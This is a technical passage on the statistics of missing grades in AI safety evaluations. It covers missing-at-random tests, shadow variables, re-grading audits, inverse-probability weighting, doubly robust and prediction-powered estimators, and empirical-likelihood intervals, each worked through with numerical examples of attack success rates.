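| Success | 45 | 36 (80%) |
| Failure | 105 | 21 (20%) |
| Missing | 50 | 28 (56%) |

The second judge flagged 57 of the 150 graded attempts, or 38%. If grades are missing at random, it should flag about the same share of the 50 ungraded attempts, or 19. It flagged 28, a difference of 2.2 standard errors.

Evaluators can also estimate how many of the 50 attempts succeeded. If the second judge is as accurate on the ungraded outputs as on the graded ones, it flags 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures among them, so

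0.80 × m + 0.20 × (1 − m) = 0.56

The solution is m = 0.60, or 30 successes out of 50. Together with the 1 success expected among the standard attempts and the 74 observed, this makes 105 successes, an overall rate of 21.0%.

Statisticians call the second judge's verdict a shadow variable. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, define this as a variable that is recorded for every subject and related to the outcome, but unrelated to missingness among subjects with the same outcome and recorded features. Their example is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut, in which some teachers' assessments were missing but every child had a report from a parent. A parent's report helps predict the teacher's assessment but is unlikely to affect whether the teacher responds.

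The second judge doesn't have to be unbiased. If it were equally lenient on graded and ungraded outputs, its leniency would already be included in the 80% and 20%. Philipp and colleagues found such leniency in four of five language models, which rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did.

The second judge's accuracy does affect precision. With these numbers, the 95% interval for m runs from about 34% to 86%. If the second judge had flagged 60% of successes and 40% of failures, the interval would have run from 0% to 100%. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) studies this loss of information in detail and cites earlier proofs that, as a shadow variable's link to the outcome vanishes, any valid interval must stop ruling out values.

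A more serious problem is that both judges read the same text. Suppose the first judge refuses to grade outputs that name a controlled chemical, and the second tends to flag such outputs even when they are harmless. The second judge would then wrongly flag ungraded outputs more often than graded ones. If it wrongly flagged 46% of the ungraded failures instead of 20%, it would flag 28 of the 50 attempts even if MAR held exactly. Bücker found this kind of problem in a credit-scoring study, where no usable shadow variable existed because whoever decides which outcomes become visible scores the same characteristics that an analyst would want to use.

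Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, are more optimistic about using language models in this way. They argue that the shadow-variable assumption is often more plausible than MAR when the same tool measures every case. They tested this on real customer-service conversations, using language models to measure service quality where customers' ratings might be missing. Once they controlled for the customer's actual rating, the models' measurements added little or nothing to predictions of whether the rating would be missing.

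Chen and colleagues could check this only because they had the actual ratings, and they acknowledge that no one can test the assumption with the observed data alone. They advise asking the model about the outcome and leaving out information about who is likely to respond. A second judge should therefore assess whether the output meets the definition of harm, not whether the topic is sensitive. They also provide a way to relax the assumption gradually and see how much the range of possible scores widens.

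### Retries and late results

A retry sends the same output to the same judge again. Suppose the judge grades 20 of the 50 ungraded severe outputs on the second request, and 12 of those 20 are successes. That success rate is 60%, compared with 30% among the attempts graded the first time. The difference is 2.7 standard errors, which is good evidence against MAR. Evaluators have to resend the original output, because asking the tested model for a new one would start a different attempt.

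The recovered grades are weaker evidence about the 30 attempts that are still missing. Applying the 60% to them assumes that outputs the judge refuses twice are like those it refuses only once, but they may well be more extreme. Retries may also recover very little if the judge consistently refuses the same items, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to do in *JudgeSense*. They are more useful for dropped connections and malformed output, where the cause may be unrelated to the content being graded.

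Evaluators can also compare late results with early ones. Suppose connections to a test server drop at random moments, so longer agent runs are more likely to be lost. If 15% of the runs that finished within an hour succeeded, compared with 35% of those that took longer, the lost runs probably had a higher success rate than the average finished run. This assumes that unfinished runs resemble those that finished late. An agent stuck in a loop would break that assumption, because it might run indefinitely without succeeding.

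### Variables that affect only missingness

An instrument, the reverse of a shadow variable, is related to missingness but not to the outcome (*Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, 2015). *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random* (2025) adds that analysts must know in advance that the instrument is unrelated to the outcome, at least among subjects with the same recorded features.

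*Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2016) estimates how common HIV was in Mochudi, Botswana, where some people refused a test. It uses the interviewers' gender, age and years of experience as instruments. An experienced interviewer may persuade more people to take a test, but has no effect on whether they already have HIV.

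Evaluators can create an instrument by randomising how hard they try to get a grade. Suppose they split the 200 severe outputs at random into two halves, and send each output to the judge up to five times in one half but only once in the other:

| Requests allowed | Outputs | Graded | Successes | Success rate among graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to five | 100 | 90 | 33 | 36.7% |
| One | 100 | 60 | 12 | 20.0% |

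The split was random, so both halves should have about the same true success rate. Under MAR, the success rates among graded outputs should also be about the same. They differ by 2.2 standard errors, and the rate is lower in the half with more missing grades, which suggests that the judge is more likely to refuse to grade successes than failures. In the half with fewer missing grades, the true success rate must lie between 33% and 43%, whatever the 10 missing grades would have been.

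*Missing at Random or Not* (2020) develops a formal test of MAR that relies on an instrument. Observed data alone can't settle whether grades are MAR, so the test also needs an assumption about the instrument that comes from outside the data. If that assumption is wrong, a significant result may not be evidence about MAR. For example, randomly assigning outputs to different judges would change how many grades are missing, but the judges might also apply different standards. Evaluators could then mistake a difference in strictness for a failure of MAR.

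### The re-grading audit

Evaluators can check directly whether grades are missing at random with a re-grading audit, in which people grade a random sample of the ungraded attempts by hand. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed the equivalent for postal surveys in 1946, with interviewers visiting a random sample of the people who had not replied.

Suppose the evaluators draw 30 of the 60 attempts, 25 severe and 5 standard, the same proportions as in the full 60. Under MAR, about 30% of the severe attempts and 10% of the standard ones should be successes, or 7.5 + 0.5 = 8. The graders instead find 15. The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 successes, allowing for chance in both the audit and the original success rates. The excess of 7 is therefore 2.7 standard errors, and an excess this large would occur less than 1% of the time under MAR.

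The audit also provides a new estimate of the score. Half of the audited attempts succeeded, so the evaluators estimate that half of all 60 did:

(74 + 60 × 15/30) / 500 = 104/500 = 20.8%

This is called a two-phase estimate because the evaluators collect grades in two rounds. It requires only that they chose the audited attempts at random and graded them correctly, so it doesn't depend on MAR or any other assumption about why grades are missing. Kim (2026) makes a similar point in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, which proposes that humans grade a random subsample of outputs that a language model has already graded. The evaluator sets each output's chance of receiving a human grade, so nobody has to guess it.

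The variance of the estimate has two parts. With p = 0.208, it is approximately

p(1 − p)/500 + (60/500)² × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/30 − 1/60) = 0.000329 + 0.000060

The standard error is 1.97 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 24.7%. Most of this uncertainty is ordinary chance variation in 500 attempts, which would remain even if every attempt had a grade. The rest comes from auditing only 30 of the 60 ungraded attempts.

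Auditing all 60 attempts and finding 30 successes would narrow the interval only slightly, to between 17.2% and 24.4%. Auditing only 10 attempts and finding 5 successes would leave the estimate at 20.8% but widen the interval to between 15.9% and 25.7%, and the excess over MAR would be only about 1.6 standard errors. If the target is the score on this fixed set of attempts and outputs, only the smaller part of the variance counts, and the 30-attempt audit gives an interval from 19.3% to 22.3%.

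The MAR estimate of 18.0% lies inside the interval from 16.9% to 24.7%, even though the audit is strong evidence against MAR. This is possible because most of the interval's width comes from chance in which 500 attempts the evaluators ran, and this affects both estimates in the same way. The test concerns only whether the ungraded attempts succeeded more often than similar graded ones.

### Where an audit fails

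If 12 of the 60 attempts crashed or never ran, they left nothing to grade, so an audit can sample only from the other 48. If half of those were successful, the estimated total would be 98 successes plus 0 to 12 more, and the overall rate could be anywhere from 19.6% to 22.0% before allowing for sampling error. Evaluators can narrow the range by running or rerunning a random sample of the 12.

Human graders may also decline to give a grade, and may do so more often on the hardest cases. In the study of clinical questions by Philipp and colleagues, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest. If the graders in the example find 13 successes and 13 failures and cannot decide on 4 attempts, the overall estimate lies between 20.0% and 21.6%, depending on how many of those 4 were successes. An extra grader can resolve many such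 cases. Philipp and colleagues brought in another physician for most of the answers that still lacked a majority verdict, which settled 2,537 of 2,770. Of the benchmark's 19,000 answers, 374 remained without a consensus.

A harder problem is that human graders may apply a different standard from the judge's. Even with the same written guidelines, two of the physicians rating the same answer agreed only 84% of the time. If the human graders in the audit are stricter than the judge, they could find 15 successes where the judge would have found 8, and the evaluators would wrongly conclude that MAR had failed.

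Evaluators can guard against this by mixing in a sample of attempts that the judge did grade, without telling the graders which are which. Suppose the graders find 12 successes among 30 such attempts (25 severe and 5 standard), while the judge's rates predict 8. The 15 successes among the ungraded attempts are then only 3 more than the graders' standard predicts, a difference that chance could easily produce. The estimate of 20.8% would also be unreliable, because it adds 74 successes by the judge's standard to 30 by the graders'. To restate the whole score by the graders' standard, evaluators need human grades for a planned sample of all the attempts.

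### Likely mechanisms and checks by cause

The best check depends on why the grades are missing, so evaluators should audit each common cause separately if it accounts for enough missing grades. The mechanisms below are starting assumptions.

| Cause of the missing grade | Most plausible mechanism | Check that could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ran out, shuffled queue | MCAR | Compare the recorded features of attempts that ran and attempts that did not |
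| Budget ran out, ordered queue | MAR, given whatever determined the order | Run a random sample of the skipped attempts |
| Server outage unrelated to the attempt | MCAR, or MAR given the time and server | Rerun the lost attempts and compare their success rate with that of similar finished ones |
| Crash or lost connection more common in long runs | MNAR, unless the log records run length | Compare late and early results, then rerun a random sample with more robust equipment |
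| Judge refuses because of the prompt's topic | MAR, given the topic | Audit ungraded attempts and compare them with graded ones on the same topic |
| Judge refuses because of what the output contains | MNAR | Audit with a blind sample of graded attempts, looking for equal success rates |
| Malformed judge output | MAR, given the judge, its instructions and the output's length | Recover verdicts from the raw text or by retrying, and compare them with first-pass grades |
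| Judge abstains on difficult cases | MNAR | Audit with specialist graders, plus an extra grader for disagreements |
| Provider's filter hides the output | MNAR | Repeat a random sample of the attempts with the filter off, if the provider allows it |

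## Intervals from the normal approximation

The simplest interval for the 500-attempt example extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the complete-case estimate of 16.8%, from 13.3% to 20.3%. It would be valid if the grades were missing completely at random, but the missing rates for standard and severe attempts differ, which rules that out.

Suppose instead that the grades are missing at random given severity, and that the true success rates are 10% and 30%. Complete-case estimates then scatter around 16.8% rather than the true overall rate of 18.0%.

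That bias is about two-thirds of a standard error, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only about 90% of the time. As a rule of thumb, intervals start to deteriorate once the bias exceeds about 40% of the estimate's standard deviation (Kang and Schafer, 2008, *Demystifying Double Robustness*).

### Weighting by the graded share

Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias by counting each graded attempt in proportion to one over its chance of being graded. Evaluators can estimate that chance from the share of each group that has grades. Each graded standard attempt then counts as 300/290 = 1.034 attempts, and each graded severe one as 200/150 = 1.333:

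(29 × 1.034 + 45 × 1.333) / 500 = (30 + 60) / 500 = 18.0%

Multiplying each group's success rate by its share of the planned attempts gives the same answer (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%). With only two groups, weighting the graded attempts is equivalent to filling in each missing grade with its group's average.

For the standard error, let m(X) be the average grade among attempts with recorded features X, s²(X) the variance of those grades, and π(X) the chance that such an attempt has a grade. As before, Y is the grade and R is 1 if the evaluator has it. Each attempt contributes one term to the estimate:

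m(X) + (R / π(X)) × (Y − m(X))

Each attempt contributes its group's success rate. A graded attempt also contributes its deviation from that rate, scaled up to represent the ungraded attempts in the group.

These terms vary for two reasons. Groups have different success rates, which contributes Var{m(X)}. Within a group, a grade deviates from the average with variance s²(X). The deviation enters the term with probability π(X), and dividing it by π(X) divides its square by π(X)². The within-group variance is therefore π(X) × s²(X)/π(X)², or s²(X)/π(X). This step needs the MAR assumption, because it treats the graded attempts as typical of their group. Adding the two parts and dividing by the number of attempts gives

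variance of the estimate = ( Var{m(X)} + E[ s²(X) / π(X) ] ) / n

where E is the average over all attempts. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, where π(X) is the chance that a human checks an output.

| Attempts | Share of all attempts | m | s² = m(1 − m) | π | s²/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
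| Standard | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.967 | 0.0931 |
| Severe | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.750 | 0.2800 |

The variance between groups is 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.18)² + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.18)² = 0.0096. The average of s²/π is 0.6 × 0.0931 + 0.4 × 0.2800 = 0.1679. The standard error is therefore

SE = √( (0.0096 + 0.1679) / 500 ) = 0.0188

or 1.88 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 14.3% to 21.7%.

With all 500 grades, the standard error would have been 1.72 points. The 440 available grades are as informative as about 416 grades from an evaluation with none missing, because most of the missing grades are for severe attempts, whose results vary more. An evaluator who filled in the missing grades using the 16 expected successes and treated all 500 grades as real would report a standard error of 1.72 points, which is too small.

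The interval relies on MAR, and it excludes the 25.0% that would be the rate if all 50 ungraded severe attempts had succeeded.

### The standard error for a fixed set

The 1.88 points apply to a claim about the wider population of attempts. If the claim covers only the 500 outputs that the model actually produced, the standard error is much smaller. Gao and colleagues write the variance in a second form that shows why:

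variance of the estimate = ( Var(Y) + E[ s²(X) × (1 − π(X)) / π(X) ] ) / n

Var(Y) is the ordinary variation in grades from one attempt to another, here 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476. For a fixed set of outputs there is no other draw to consider, so this part drops out. What remains is the uncertainty due to missing grades:

SE = √( (0.6 × 0.0031 + 0.4 × 0.0700) / 500 ) = 0.0077

The standard error is 0.77 points, and the interval runs from 16.5% to 19.5%.

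Counting successes gives the same result. The evaluators know that 74 of the graded attempts succeeded, so only the number of successes among the 60 ungraded attempts is uncertain. They estimate that number at 16, with a standard error of about 3.9. Dividing the standard error by the 500 total attempts gives 0.77 percentage points.

When the prompts are fixed but the claim is about the model's average performance over repeated runs, the standard error is between 0.77 and 1.88 points. One run per prompt is not enough to determine where in that range it falls, because it doesn't separate differences between prompts from the model's variation on the same prompt.

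### The doubly robust estimate

Real logs record more than severity. With topic, prompt length, tested model and wording of the instructions all in play, most combinations contain too few attempts for a reliable group average. Evaluators then need one model to predict the chance of a grade, π̂(X), and another to predict the grade itself, m̂(X). The doubly robust estimate uses both:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [ m̂(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ / π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) ]

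The estimator averages the predictions over all attempts, then corrects that average using the weighted prediction errors on the graded ones. Evaluators can get a first approximation to the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the n bracketed terms by √n.

Estimators of this kind go back to *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994). Bang and Robins (2005) credit a 1999 paper by Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing that the estimate is doubly robust, meaning it is consistent if either model is right. Survey statisticians had already proposed the same kind of correction in 1976, according to Kang and Schafer.

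The 500-attempt example shows how the protection works. Suppose a careless evaluator gives every attempt the same 88% chance of a grade, or predicts a 20% success rate for every attempt:

| Chance of a grade | Predicted success rate | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (96.7% and 75%) | Right (10% and 30%) | 18.0% | 0.0 | 18.0% |
| Wrong (88% for all) | Right (10% and 30%) | 18.0% | 0.0 | 18.0% |
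| Right (96.7% and 75%) | Wrong (20% for all) | 20.0% | −2.0 | 18.0% |
| Wrong (88% for all) | Wrong (20% for all) | 20.0% | −3.2 | 16.8% |

If the predictions are right, the errors on graded attempts average zero in each group, so the weights don't matter. If the weights are right, the correction removes any bias in the predictions. If both are wrong, the estimate can be biased, as the complete-case estimate can.

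In general, the bias is the average over all attempts of

(1 − π/π̂) × (m̂ − m)

Since this is a product, two modest errors can produce a very small bias. If π/π̂ is always within 10% of 1 and the predictions are never off by more than 10 points, the bias is at most 1 point. But π̂ is in the denominator, so the first factor can be very large when the estimated chance of a grade is close to zero.

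### Attempts with almost no chance of a grade

Suppose 20 of the 200 severe attempts concern one chemical and the judge graded only one of them. If the evaluators treat these 20 as a separate group, that one grade has a weight of 20, and the estimate is 16.9% if the graded attempt failed and 20.6% if it succeeded.

The calculated standard error does not reflect this. If the true success rate for the chemical is also 30%, the variance formula gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. But evaluators have to estimate s² from the grades, and a single grade has no variation, so the chemical group appears to add nothing to the within-group variance. The calculated standard error is then only 1.8 or 1.9 points, depending on the grade.

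Kang and Schafer showed how large the errors can be when the modeling mistakes are less obvious. They simulated a population with an average outcome of 210, in which half of the outcomes were missing and the observed ones averaged 200. Four features determined both the outcome and the chance of observing it. The analyst saw only distorted versions of those features, but models fitted to them looked reasonable, and their predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct models' predictions. The table gives the root-mean-square error over 1,000 samples of 1,000 units each.

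| Method | Everything right | Weights wrong | Predictions wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting only | 1.81 | 12.10 | n/a | n/a |
| Prediction only | 1.17 | n/a | 1.72 | n/a |
| Doubly robust | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.75 | 157.21 |

The doubly robust estimate did well whenever at least one model was right. When both were slightly wrong, it was far worse than averaging the wrong predictions. Its root-mean-square error was 157.21, mostly because of a few samples with enormous weights, but its median error was still 5.32, compared with 1.15 for averaging the predictions. The root-mean-square error had been only 12.96 with samples of 200, so more data didn't help.

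This was one invented population, and the problem is somewhat less severe when grades are zero or one. If evaluators divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, a weighted success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The rate can still depend almost entirely on a few attempts, so the results should include the smallest graded share and the largest weight.

One remedy is to cap the largest weights. Another is to sort attempts into a few groups by their estimated chance of a grade. In Kang and Schafer's simulation, grouping cut the error from 12.10 to 3.19 when the weighting model was wrong. Kang and Schafer advise against deleting the attempts with large weights, because those are most like the attempts without grades. In the chemical example, merging the 20 attempts with the other severe ones would bring the standard error back to 1.88 points, but this assumes that attacks involving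 the chemical succeed as often as the other severe attacks.

### Human grades on a random subset

Evaluators often leave grades missing on purpose. Because human grading is expensive, they may have a language-model judge score every output and ask people to grade only a random sample. The human grade is the outcome of interest, and the judge's verdict is a prediction of it. This design extends the re-grading audit from outputs without a grade to all outputs.

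Suppose a language-model judge flags 120 of 500 outputs as harmful, or 24%, and people grade 100 outputs drawn at random:

| Human grade | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 15 | 3 |
| Failure | 10 | 72 |

Of the same 100 outputs, the human graders count 18 as successes and the judge counts 25, so the judge overstates the success rate by about 7 points. Subtracting this from the judge's 24% success rate on all outputs gives a corrected estimate of 17.0%. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI).

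PPI is a special case of the doubly robust estimate, with m̂ set to the judge's verdict and π̂ set to 100/500 for every output. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) also places PPI in this class when labels are missing completely at random. The weights are correct because the evaluators drew the sample themselves. With correct weights, a poor prediction may reduce precision but doesn't add bias, as *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains. If evaluators have to estimate the chance of a grade from recorded features, they have only the weaker, large-sample guarantee of double robustness.

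Another way to write the estimate shows where the gain in precision comes from:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1, this is PPI: 18% + (24% − 25%) = 17%. The sample happened to contain slightly more flagged outputs than the full set, so the estimate moves down. With λ = 0, the judge has no effect. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ between 0 and 1 that minimises the variance. If F is the judge's verdict (1 for flagged, 0 otherwise), the standard error here is

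SE = √( Var(Y)/500 + Var(Y − λF) × (1/100 − 1/500) )

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades only (λ = 0) | 18.0% | 3.8 points | 10.5% to 25.5% |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 17.0% | 3.6 points | 9.9% to 24.1% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.56) | 17.4% | 3.2 points | 11.2% to 23.7% |

PPI barely improves on the human grades alone, even though the judge agrees with people on 87% of the outputs. Most attacks fail, so a judge that flagged nothing would agree 82% of the time. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPI helps only if the variance of the predictions is less than twice their covariance with the true outcomes. Here the variance is 0.188 and twice the covariance is 0.210. If the judge had wrongly flagged 17 failed attacks in the sample instead of 10, PPI would have been less precise than the human grades alone.

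PPI++ avoids this in large samples, but evaluators have to estimate λ, which adds error. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human grades alone only if the correlation between predictions and outcomes exceeds 1/√(k − 2), where k is the number of human grades. The threshold is about 0.10 with 100 human grades, which most judges should exceed, but it rises to 0.35 with only 10.

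Another danger is tuning the judge on the same human grades that are later used to correct it. An evaluator might revise the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with people on the 100 sampled outputs. The judge would then make fewer errors on those outputs than on the other 400, and the correction would be too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and found in housing-price data that it made intervals too narrow. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using separate grades for tuning or by cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.

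PPI also requires the human-graded outputs to be a random sample. Song and colleagues point out that standard PPI isn't doubly robust if the chance of a human grade depends on recorded features, because it gives every output the same weight. If people grade mostly severe outputs, the correction mostly reflects the judge's errors on those, which may differ from its errors on other outputs.

Lee and colleagues offer an alternative for sets of human grades that evaluators collected separately. They estimate how often the judge recognises successes (q₁) and failures (q₀), then solve for the true rate:

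estimate = (judge's rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the human-graded set. PPI was biased whenever the two rates differed, but this estimate was not. It assumes the judge has the same error rates in both sets, which is similar to the assumption behind using a second judge to test MAR. It can also be much less precise. With q₁ = 15/18 and q₀ = 72/82, the estimate for the example is 16.6%, and the standard error would be about 5.4 points if the 100 human grades came from a separate set. PPI++ is the better choice when evaluators can draw a random sample.

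### How many human grades are needed

Kim uses the variance formula to plan the number of human grades in advance. In her two-stage design, the language model grades N outputs, and each has a probability π of receiving a human grade. Let R² be the squared correlation between the human grades and predictions based on the language model's. The study is as precise as one with n* human grades and no language model, where

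1/n* = (1/N) × [ 1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − R²) ]

The 1 in the brackets is the variance that would remain if people graded every output, and the rest is the variance added by the missing human grades. In the PPI example, R² is about 0.40, so 100 human grades and 500 judge verdicts give the same precision as about 147 human grades alone.

In Kim's main example, the target is the precision of 200 human grades, and R² = 0.70. If the language model grades 2,000 outputs, 65 human grades are enough. With 400 outputs, she suggests 100, although 93 would satisfy the formula. Grading more outputs by machine cannot reduce the number of human grades needed below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. A weak judge saves almost no human grading: with a target of 100 and R² = 0.1, doubling the outputs from 200 to 400 reduces the human grades needed only from 95 to 92. With R² = 0.8, it reduces them from 33 to 25.

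People can also grade more of the outputs on which the judge is less reliable. In another of Kim's examples, 500 outputs have R² = 0.8, another 500 have R² = 0.3, and the target is again 200. The design that needs the fewest human grades has 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. By Kim's formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101, so the realistic saving is 7%. Across the designs she compares with equal sampling, the largest saving is 12.9%. She also contrasts the 94-grade design with one that needs 195, but that one puts most of the human grading where the judge is already reliable.

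Gao and colleagues show that an output's chance of getting a human grade should be proportional to the standard deviation of that grade, given everything known about the output beforehand. For the standard and severe attempts, this means dividing 100 human grades about equally between the groups instead of 60 to 40, which lowers the standard error by less than 0.1 points before the judge's verdicts are used. The rule matters more when some grades are nearly certain in advance and others are about equally likely to go either way. Gao and colleagues also set a minimum chance of a human grade for every output. Without it, humans would almost never check outputs whose grades seem certain, and the few they did check would have huge weights.

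Kim calculated her numbers from the formula rather than from experiments, and they depend on knowing R² beforehand. She warns that overestimating R² in a pilot study will result in collecting too few human grades, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The design also assumes that human grades are correct, which is questionable when graders often disagree.

### When human graders drop out

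A random sample stops being random if some graders don't finish. Crowdworkers may opt out of rating disturbing content, or evaluators may exclude them for failing attention checks. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the missing ratings. It also corrects for differences between the raters and outputs in an evaluation and those in actual use.

Their estimate averages predicted ratings over the target population, then adds a weighted correction from the completed human ratings. The weight is ω/π, where π is the chance that a rater completes the rating and ω is how common that kind of rater and output is in the target population relative to the evaluation. To improve the predictions, they ask a language model to rate each output as a person with given demographics would, and use these "persona" ratings as an extra feature.

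The interval is valid only if the error in the weights multiplied by the error in the predictions shrinks faster than 1/√n. Each error can therefore shrink fairly slowly, as it does with flexible machine-learning models, provided that both shrink together.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three data sets. The first was entirely synthetic. The second used 1,000 real conversations from a collection called PRISM, with GPT-5 simulating human helpfulness ratings. The third used 300 conversations from DICES, a safety data set, each with 25 real human ratings of harmfulness. They then removed ratings and changed the mix of raters and outputs by controlled amounts. Although they simulated the dropout, it is a real problem in both collections. In DICES, 15.4% of raters failed attention checks, and 6.9% of those in PRISM gave no ratings after the opening survey.

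The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true average, across all the conditions tested:

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI (a later refinement of PPI) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, separate models for ω and π | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, ω/π learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

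The methods in the last two rows use the same formula and differ only in how they obtain the weights. Dividing one estimate by another gives erratic results when the denominator is small, especially if the features come from text. Learning the ratio in a single step avoids that division. The better coverage came with wider intervals, which averaged 0.09 points wide on DICES's four-point harm scale, compared with 0.03 for PPI++.

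These results are strong evidence against applying PPI++ unchanged to a sample that is no longer random. They don't show how much of the failure came from missing ratings, because most conditions also changed the mix of raters and outputs. The method still assumes MAR given the recorded features, and in the PRISM and DICES tests the only record of an output's content was a 15-number summary of its text. If raters abandon outputs because of something that summary doesn't capture, the estimate may still be biased. Even without that problem, coverage on DICES, the only one of the three with real human ratings, was 9 percentage points below the intended 95%.

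## Intervals and regions from empirical likelihood

A normal-approximation interval extends equally far above and below the score, even when the grades are skewed and the interval should be asymmetric. It can also run past the lowest or highest possible score. Empirical likelihood avoids both problems by testing candidate scores one at a time. For each candidate, evaluators find the most nearly equal weights on the observed grades that would produce that score. The interval contains the candidates that need little reweighting.

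In *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence-Intervals for a Single Functional*, Owen (1988) used this idea to build intervals for averages and for quantiles such as the median. In *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Regions*, Owen (1990) justified joint regions for several averages.

### Reweighting the observed grades

The likelihood of a distribution is the chance that it would have produced the data in hand. Most likelihood methods assume a formula for the distribution, such as the normal curve. Empirical likelihood assumes only that the distribution puts some weight wᵢ on each observed grade, so the likelihood is the product of the n weights. That product is largest when every weight is 1/n, which gives the ordinary average. For any other proposed score μ, evaluators calculate the ratio

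R(μ) = max Πᵢ n wᵢ, subject to wᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ wᵢ Yᵢ = μ

R(μ) is 1 if μ is the observed average, and it falls towards 0 as μ moves away.

This looks like a search over hundreds of weights, but a Lagrange multiplier reduces it to a search for one number. Maximising the sum of log wᵢ under the two constraints gives 1/wᵢ = η + nλ(Yᵢ − μ), where η and λ are the multipliers. Multiplying both sides by wᵢ and adding up over all the grades shows that η = n. The weights are therefore

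wᵢ = (1/n) × 1 / (1 + λ(Yᵢ − μ))

and λ is the value that makes the weighted average equal μ. It follows that

−2 log R(μ) = 2 Σᵢ log(1 + λ(Yᵢ − μ))

With 74 successes among 440 graded attempts, the solution is λ = (0.168 − μ) / (μ(1 − μ)). For a proposed score of 20%, λ is about −0.20, which raises the weight of each success by 19% and lowers the weight of each failure by 4%. The table gives the weights as multiples of 1/440.

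| Proposed score | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure | −2 log R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0% | 0.71 | 1.06 | 8.7 |
| 15.0% | 0.89 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 16.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 20.0% | 1.19 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 25.0% | 1.49 | 0.90 | 17.1 |

The cutoff comes from a theorem that Wilks proved for parametric models in 1938 and Owen later extended to empirical likelihood. If μ is the true score, −2 log R(μ) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. Its value is therefore at most 3.84, or 1.96 squared, about 95% of the time. The 95% interval contains every score μ for which −2 log R(μ) is at most 3.84.

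In the general form that *Bayesian computation via empirical likelihood* (2012) reproduces from Owen's book, the theorem requires only that the data be independent draws from one distribution with finite, nonzero variance. The lecture slides *Empirical Likelihood Based Methods in Statistics* (2016) call it odd that fitting n − 1 free weights to n observations causes no problems.

In the example, the interval runs from 13.5% to 20.5%, compared with 13.3% to 20.3% from the normal approximation. It is also identical to an older interval. With yes-or-no grades the successes share the weight μ equally and the failures share 1 − μ, so

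R(μ) = (μ/0.168)⁷⁴ × ((1 − μ)/0.832)³⁶⁶

This is the likelihood ratio for the binomial distribution, the standard model for counts of successes. Evaluators who have one pass-or-fail metric and no missing grades therefore gain nothing from empirical likelihood that the binomial formula doesn't already give them. (If there are no successes at all, the binomial formula still gives a usable interval, but empirical likelihood collapses to the single point 0%.)

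### Skewed scores and range limits

The method is more useful when judges give graded scores. Suppose a judge rates 100 outputs for harm from 0 to 10, and gives 92 of them a 0, six a 1 and two a 10. The average is 0.26, with a standard error of 0.14.

| Method | 95% interval for average harm |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.02 to 0.54 |
| Empirical likelihood | 0.08 to 0.66 |

The normal interval includes negative harm, which is impossible on this scale. Empirical likelihood cannot produce a negative limit because no set of weights gives an average outside the range of the observed scores. The empirical-likelihood interval also extends more than twice as far above the average as below it. This makes sense because two outputs supply 20 of the 26 points, and a sample of 100 could easily have missed one of them. The upper limit usually matters more for a safety evaluation, and the normal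 approximation puts it 0.12 lower than empirical likelihood does.

The range limit also has a drawback. If a rare output would score 10 but none appears in the sample, empirical likelihood gives a score of 10 no weight.

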